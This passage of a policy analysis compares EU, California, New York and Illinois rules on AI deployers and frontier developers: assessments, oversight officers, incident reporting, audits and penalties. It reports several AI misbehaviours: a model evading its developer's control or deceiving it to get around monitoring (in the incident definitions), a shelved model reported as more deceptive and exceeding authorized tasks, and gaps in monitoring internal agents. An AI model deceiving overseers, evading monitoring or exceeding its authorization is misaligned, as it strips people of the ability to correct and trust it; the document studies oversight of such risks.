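| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The date, and how much a deployer can reuse | December 2, 2027 |
| AI literacy | The standard, from "ensure" to "support" | Since February 2025; the weaker version since July 27, 2026 |

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight of each high-risk system to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them.

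The overseers most resemble risk officers at banks, since their usefulness depends on whether they can stop something. The article rightly mentions authority, but it doesn't specify whom the overseers report to or protect them from dismissal as the GDPR protects privacy officers. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that teams point to an organizational chart and assume it proves oversight. A chart shows who has the job but not whether that person has ever overruled the system. A regulator could learn more by asking how often the overseers disagreed with the system and what happened next.

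The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. It must describe how the deployer will use the system, whom the system may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance must write one. The Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, health care, social services and housing as examples of public services. An ordinary private employer that uses hiring software doesn't have to write an assessment, although hiring is a high-risk use.

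Canada's assessment is again the closest precedent, but the European one produces no score that triggers specific safeguards. Deployers write the assessment before first using a system and update it if they think something has changed, so there is no fixed yearly review. They send the results to the regulator, which could be useful if the regulator reads them.

The 2026 regulation lets deployers copy relevant parts of their existing privacy assessment or refer to them. This saves deployers from writing the same thing twice, but it also makes it easier to produce a new assessment without thinking about harms other than loss of privacy, such as a benefits system wrongly rejecting people with unusual work histories.

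The **AI literacy** duty most resembles annual security training and is the only one of the three that already applies. It originally required organizations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. The EU changed this because it burdened companies, particularly small ones. The law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, advises businesses to record the measures they take, but these records would measure only activity.

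For some systems, the delay will last beyond the new dates, because a high-risk system already on the market by the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward. The exemption also covers later copies of the same system. A vendor that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool in 2029, and an employer that buys it in 2029 won't have the oversight duty for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

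This gives vendors a reason to launch products before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterward, even if a redesign would make them fairer. It also weakens a natural experiment comparing tools launched just before and just after the deadline, because the vendors that rushed to beat it may be those whose tools would have had the most trouble complying.

### California's assessments and signatures

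California's privacy rules, which took effect on January 1, 2026, include similar duties. The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households.

In California, a business must assess the risk before it begins certain uses of personal information. These include processing sensitive information and training automated decision-making technology, according to Skadden's *California's Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* (2026). The assessments most resemble those the GDPR requires before a risky new use of data. The business must review each assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* (2026).

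By April 1, 2028, the business must send the state's privacy agency a summary of its assessments from 2026 and 2027. After that, it must send a summary by April 1 for any assessments done in the previous year. The agency and the attorney general can demand the full reports, according to FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025). The agency would learn most by requesting full reports at random, since a business chooses what to put in a summary.

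A member of the executive management team must sign the filing under penalty of perjury. That person must know enough about the assessment to provide accurate information and have the authority to submit it. Baker McKenzie's *Now It's Personal* notes that few people will qualify, because executive teams typically have a dozen members or fewer.

Like the UK's rules for senior bankers, the signature requirement puts an individual at risk. But while a UK manager must take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, the California executive swears only that the information is true. An executive could therefore commit perjury by signing for an assessment that nobody did, but not by signing an honest summary of a careless one. The rule seems best suited to stopping fraud like that of Peter Madoff, who wrote reports of reviews that never took place. It should also make some executives ask their staff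 about the assessment before signing.

California also requires businesses whose data processing poses a significant security risk to undergo annual cybersecurity audits, and a senior manager must attest that the audit took place. This requirement most resembles the security attestations that US hospitals made to receive federal money.

### Automated decisions in California

A separate part of the California rules covers automated decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, jobs and health care, and applies from January 1, 2027. A business must give notice before using the technology, as New York employers must, and provide information about how it reached a decision. It must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, which again resembles a workplace grievance procedure.

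California's duties for automated decisions apply only if the technology substantially replaces human judgment. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with Colorado's broader test. Suppose a recruiter understands an AI tool's scores, reads every résumé alongside them, and can overrule them. California's rules don't apply, but Colorado's probably do if the scores affect who gets an interview.

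The narrower definition could still change conduct, because a company that wants to avoid the rules may start having someone read the résumés properly. It may also just claim that someone does, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

Under another exception, California doesn't require a business to offer an opt-out or appeal for a tool that it uses only to assess an applicant's ability, provided the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This could encourage testing, because an employer that wants to rely on the exception has a good reason to check whether the tool meets both conditions.

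### How a comparison across states could work

Most of these duties have no outcome evidence yet because they haven't started or have only just begun. The EU's literacy duty is older, but it began in every member country at once, so it has no obvious comparison group.

Researchers will have a better opportunity when the Colorado and California rules start on January 1, 2027. They could use difference-in-differences to compare hiring or rental decisions in each state with those in similar states without such rules.

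If a law narrowed the gap in interview rates between equally qualified white and Black applicants by one percentage point, detecting the effect could take hundreds of thousands of applications. That is probably too many for a study with fictitious applicants, but large employers and software vendors have records on that scale. They would have to keep their records from before 2027 and share them, either voluntarily or because a regulator compelled them.

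Lending would be a poorer test of the Colorado law because little may change for borrowers. Federal law already requires lenders to explain why they refused credit, and a lender whose federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements doesn't have to send a second one.

Comparing Colorado with California might suggest whether assessments add anything to notices and human review, but it couldn't isolate the effect of assessments because the two states also cover different tools and companies. Researchers could use California's revenue threshold by comparing companies just above and just below about $28 million, leaving out those that meet another threshold. Colorado has no size threshold, so a sudden difference at that revenue level in California but not in Colorado would probably be due to California's rules.

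As in New York, both comparisons could miss improvements to tools that vendors sell nationwide, or show no effect because companies ignored the rules. Researchers could check whether companies in Colorado comply by asking volunteers who were turned down for a job or an apartment to request an explanation and a human review, then counting how many companies responded. This would cost about as little as Soltes's test calls to corporate hotlines, and the attorney general's office could do it too.

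## Safety frameworks, responsible officers and audits at frontier AI developers

Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions concern everyday harms, such as unfair job rejections. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now also have duties meant to prevent much rarer and larger harms. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

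The disasters these laws are meant to prevent are too rare for yearly counts to show whether the laws work. The best available test is whether a duty led a developer to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done, such as delaying a model or fixing a weakness.

### Three state laws and a European code

The state laws share most of their wording. Each requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The laws let each company choose its own thresholds and precautions.

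California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first and has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a revised version, closer to California's law, in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it in early July 2026, and its framework and audit duties begin in January 2028.

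The European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that its duties would cover about 5 to 15 companies. A company that doesn't sign the code must meet the Act's requirements in another way.

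| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | No named person | Three contacts for the regulator | Three contacts for the regulator; auditor assesses senior staff's authority | Risk duties assigned at every level, up to senior management |
| Framework review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
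| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No compliance audit, but outside tests of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

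### Contacts and officers

None of the state laws requires an oversight officer. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must give the regulator the names of a contact and two substitutes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes the contact responsible for receiving government inquiries. The contact doesn't have to be senior, have access to the board or have a say over releases. It is useful for a regulator to know whom to call, but that person may have no influence over the model.

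The European code goes much further, requiring companies that sign it to define and document who oversees, manages and monitors systemic risk, and who provides assurance that the controls work, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The executive in charge of monitoring, such as a chief risk officer, can't also run research or product development. This rule addresses the kind of conflict of interest found in US agencies where the chief AI officer also chooses the agency's technology.

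The code also comes closest to a rule about releases. A company that signs it must base its decision to proceed with a model on whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can follow the process strictly and still make a lenient decision.

California and Illinois also rely on employees to report problems. Both states require large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. California's text contains all of these requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the Illinois process as going beyond California's law. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

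A reporting channel may be more useful at an AI developer than at most companies because outsiders rarely see an unreleased model. But the protections mainly cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

### What the yearly review covers

The state laws require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The required review covers only the document, so a developer could comply by having someone reread it. The developer doesn't have to check whether its staff followed the framework, or publish anything if it decides that no change is necessary.

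If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can legally weaken the framework as long as it does so publicly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends required transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a good reason not to write today's safety tests into law, because a fixed list might have been obsolete before New York's law took effect.

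The laws have the drawback of making precise promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one company promises not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for help with biological weapons, and another promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". If both skip the test, only the first has clearly broken the law. New York's law may help a little because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, wording that California's law lacks.

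The European code requires more of the companies that sign it. A company must update its framework whenever necessary to keep it "state-of-the-art" and record how and why it changed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code. It must also carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. A company can't defend a weak framework just by showing that it followed the framework, although the regulator would need experts who know the state of the art. The people who led the code's drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

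### Incidents that developers must report

California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. In New York and Illinois, the deadline is 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. All three laws also require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

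The narrow definition matters more than these deadlines. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied a dangerous model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer might not have to report the theft under this part of the definition. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it kills or injures someone.

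A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for tests is sensible, because developers would otherwise have a reason not to look for deception. But it also means the state may never learn about the most worrying test results.

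Developers must also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These summaries could be more informative than incident reports because developers must send them even when nothing has gone wrong. They are confidential, so the public can't tell how thorough they are.

Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals each year of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A total of zero would be as hard to interpret as a year without enforcement actions. It might only mean that nothing developers noticed fit the narrow definition of an incident.

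### Whether the penalties are large enough

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The European Commission, which gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York's and Illinois's laws don't give anyone else a right to sue over violations, so a competitor or a person harmed by a model can't use them to claim damages. California lets safety staff sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. Illinois and New York also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty for doing so is only $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed.

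A finding that a company broke its own safety promises could still cost it far more than the fine, by driving away customers or helping plaintiffs in other lawsuits. This gives the laws some force, but only if someone discovers the violation. New York and Illinois are better equipped to do that than Colorado, which gave its attorney general's department money for less than half an employee. Both states charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. New York is also creating an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules on reporting.

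### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, which leaves in place much of the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. The Illinois General Assembly added some safeguards. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report and disclose any conflicts of interest. But the Act doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor or require anyone to recheck the auditor's work. Its penalties apply to developers, not to auditors who file a false report.

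Because there are so few developers, auditors may also depend heavily on each client. An auditor with three clients could lose a third of its income if one left. But good auditors will also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. A developer that dismisses a critical auditor may struggle to find another, and the change would look suspicious. It isn't clear which side will need the other more.

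The auditor decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements about risk. If the company promises in its framework to run a certain test before every release, the auditor checks whether it did so each time. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the test was a good one or whether the model is safe. The audit report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements.

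The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. This may be the most valuable part of the audit. Researchers studying banks had to infer a risk officer's power from pay and job titles, but an auditor can read emails, interview staff, and ask what happened the last time a safety officer objected to a release. Latham & Watkins suggest that companies prepare by formally naming a chief AI safety officer, setting up board oversight, and writing down how staff should escalate an incident. Companies can easily produce such documents, so an auditor who only collects them will learn little.

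The Illinois audit doesn't cover the parts of the Act on incident reports and whistleblowers. Leaving out incident reports is strange, because the Act lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead only if that rule requires audits of incident reporting.

The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and forbid copying or even note-taking. These restrictions can prevent leaks of security measures or dangerous technical knowledge. They also make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding later, when only the developer has the documents.

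The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the version they get may be redacted too. The developer may remove only what is necessary to protect such things as trade secrets or public safety, and it must normally explain what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that.

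The company therefore first decides what its regulator can read. A lawsuit might force it to hand over the rest, but the attorney general would need a reason to sue. An employer in New York City can commission an honest bias audit and leave it unpublished, which an AI developer in Illinois can't legally do, though the developer may be able to withhold the most damaging part of its audit.

The attorney general could also use an audit as evidence in a case, since a developer that breaks its own framework has broken the law. The threat of legal action makes the audit more powerful, but it also gives developers another reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

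### Who can stop a release

Some developers created responsible officer roles before any state required a safety framework. Anthropic established a Responsible Scaling Officer in its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, the officer approved decisions to train or release models based on assessments of their capabilities and safeguards. The officer also received reports from staff who thought the company had broken the policy, alerted the board to serious cases, and settled questions about what the policy meant.

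On paper, the officer could block a release, but the policy set no procedure, such as board approval, for appointing or removing the officer. In October 2024 the role went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to ignore or fire than a compliance manager, but a chief science officer also wants the company's research to succeed and would presumably not qualify for the independent monitoring role in the European code.

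Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviewed evidence about a model and recommended safeguards. The company's leadership appointed the group and could reject its advice. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, made the final decision on a release.

OpenAI's board had more power because it could reverse the leadership's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the process. In October 2025, as part of its restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could require safeguards and halt a release. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee. An outside director has less at stake in a launch than an executive does, but depends on the company's staff for information.

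These descriptions show who had the authority to refuse approval, but not how often anyone used it. Counting refusals wouldn't show whether officers change conduct either. Refusals could be rare because teams fix problems before asking a strong officer for approval, or because a weak officer is afraid to refuse.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Several events in 2026 allow a rough test of these rules and roles. New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force, so of the state laws, only California's could have had a direct effect.

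The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model behaving deceptively or sabotaging the company's work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

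OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported that month. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had high cybersecurity capability and could also work independently for long periods, and its tests gave no clear evidence that this model could work that way.

A watchdog's complaint doesn't prove that the company violated SB 53, and only the attorney general can ask a court to fine the company. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment. The dispute shows that, under SB 53, an outsider can now point to a particular sentence in the framework and argue that the company broke the law.

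The dispute also reveals a weakness, since the company bound by the sentence wrote it and was the first to interpret it. SB 53 excuses some false statements made in good faith, but not failures to follow a framework. A court might therefore have to decide what an ambiguous safety promise meant. A cautious company could respond by clarifying the promise or weakening it. In this case the law exposed a disagreement, but only after the model's release.

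### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors continued. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases.

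The company's argument has some merit. If one careful developer stops and the others don't, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But every developer can make the same argument, so none of them would ever have to stop. A promise to pause is also most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company most, and that is when the company is most likely to reconsider.

Competition seems to have been the deciding factor. Having a responsible officer didn't prevent the change, and Kaplan, who had taken that role in 2024, defended the change in public. He may have sincerely concluded that the old policy was unwise, so this doesn't mean he failed at his job. But an officer whose task is to carry out a policy offers little protection against a decision to change it.

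SB 53 didn't prevent the change either. The law lets a developer weaken its required framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In December 2025, Anthropic had also published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. So a company can keep its most ambitious promises in a document that the state may not be able to enforce. One could defend this arrangement because companies might otherwise make no ambitious promises, but it leaves the public relying on the company's good will for the promises that matter most.

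### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In September, Reuters summarized a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

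In 2026, OpenAI tested a product, didn't like the result and gave up a planned launch. This is the best example from that year of a review that changed what a developer did. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A company has an obvious reason to say so, but giving up the launch is consistent with the claim.

It is harder to tell why the review had this effect. SB 53 may have contributed, because releasing a model in violation of the company's own framework would have been illegal. But a fine of up to $1 million is tiny compared with the value of launching a flagship model a month earlier. It is also unclear from public reports whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision or the board's committee had to intervene.

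Customers may have mattered more. Businesses don't want an AI agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about risks that fall mostly on outsiders, such as help with a biological weapon, because a model that poses those risks may still please its customers. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Nobody knows whether the same tests would have stopped a release if no replacement had been nearly ready.

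The state laws wouldn't necessarily have revealed any of this. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but not when it decides against a release. Deception in a test designed to provoke it isn't a reportable incident. The reviews that work best may leave no public record, as with the impact assessments Canadian departments write for abandoned projects, so outsiders will tend to underestimate them. Outsiders can also miss the opposite case, in which a model does badly on a test and the company releases it after changing the test.

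### Two outside reviews by METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined both companies in 2026. At Anthropic, it looked at how much AI had sped up the company's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix safety problems. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for such acceleration, whether the company has observed it or only expects it.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

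Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Giving that explanation is not the same as accepting that the August report was wrong.

The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors about an important fact can face far larger losses than SB 53's maximum penalty. Its lawyers may have wanted the disclosure whatever METR found. The company may also have reached the same conclusion from the same data. Announcing that a threshold has been met is a change in disclosure, and doesn't show that Anthropic slowed down or added safeguards.

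METR's review still added outside scrutiny that the company's own report lacked, since METR looked at internal evidence and publicly disagreed with the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true. With the evidence redacted, though, readers have to trust METR's judgment, much as readers of a redacted Illinois audit will have to trust the auditor.

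In October METR also reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it uses internally, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. This is a change in conduct rather than in disclosure, and the outside review seems to have contributed to it. But OpenAI had agreed to the review, which no state law required, so it was probably willing to fix what METR found, and it may have already planned some of the changes.

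The Illinois audit will guarantee outsiders some access even at a developer that would rather refuse. But its auditors will mainly check whether a company followed its own framework, whereas METR could check whether Anthropic's account of its progress was accurate. The Act leaves some room for that broader question because the audit also covers the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes this part seriously would have to test a company's claims against its internal data, but a less careful one could sign the report after only comparing the framework with a list of completed procedures.
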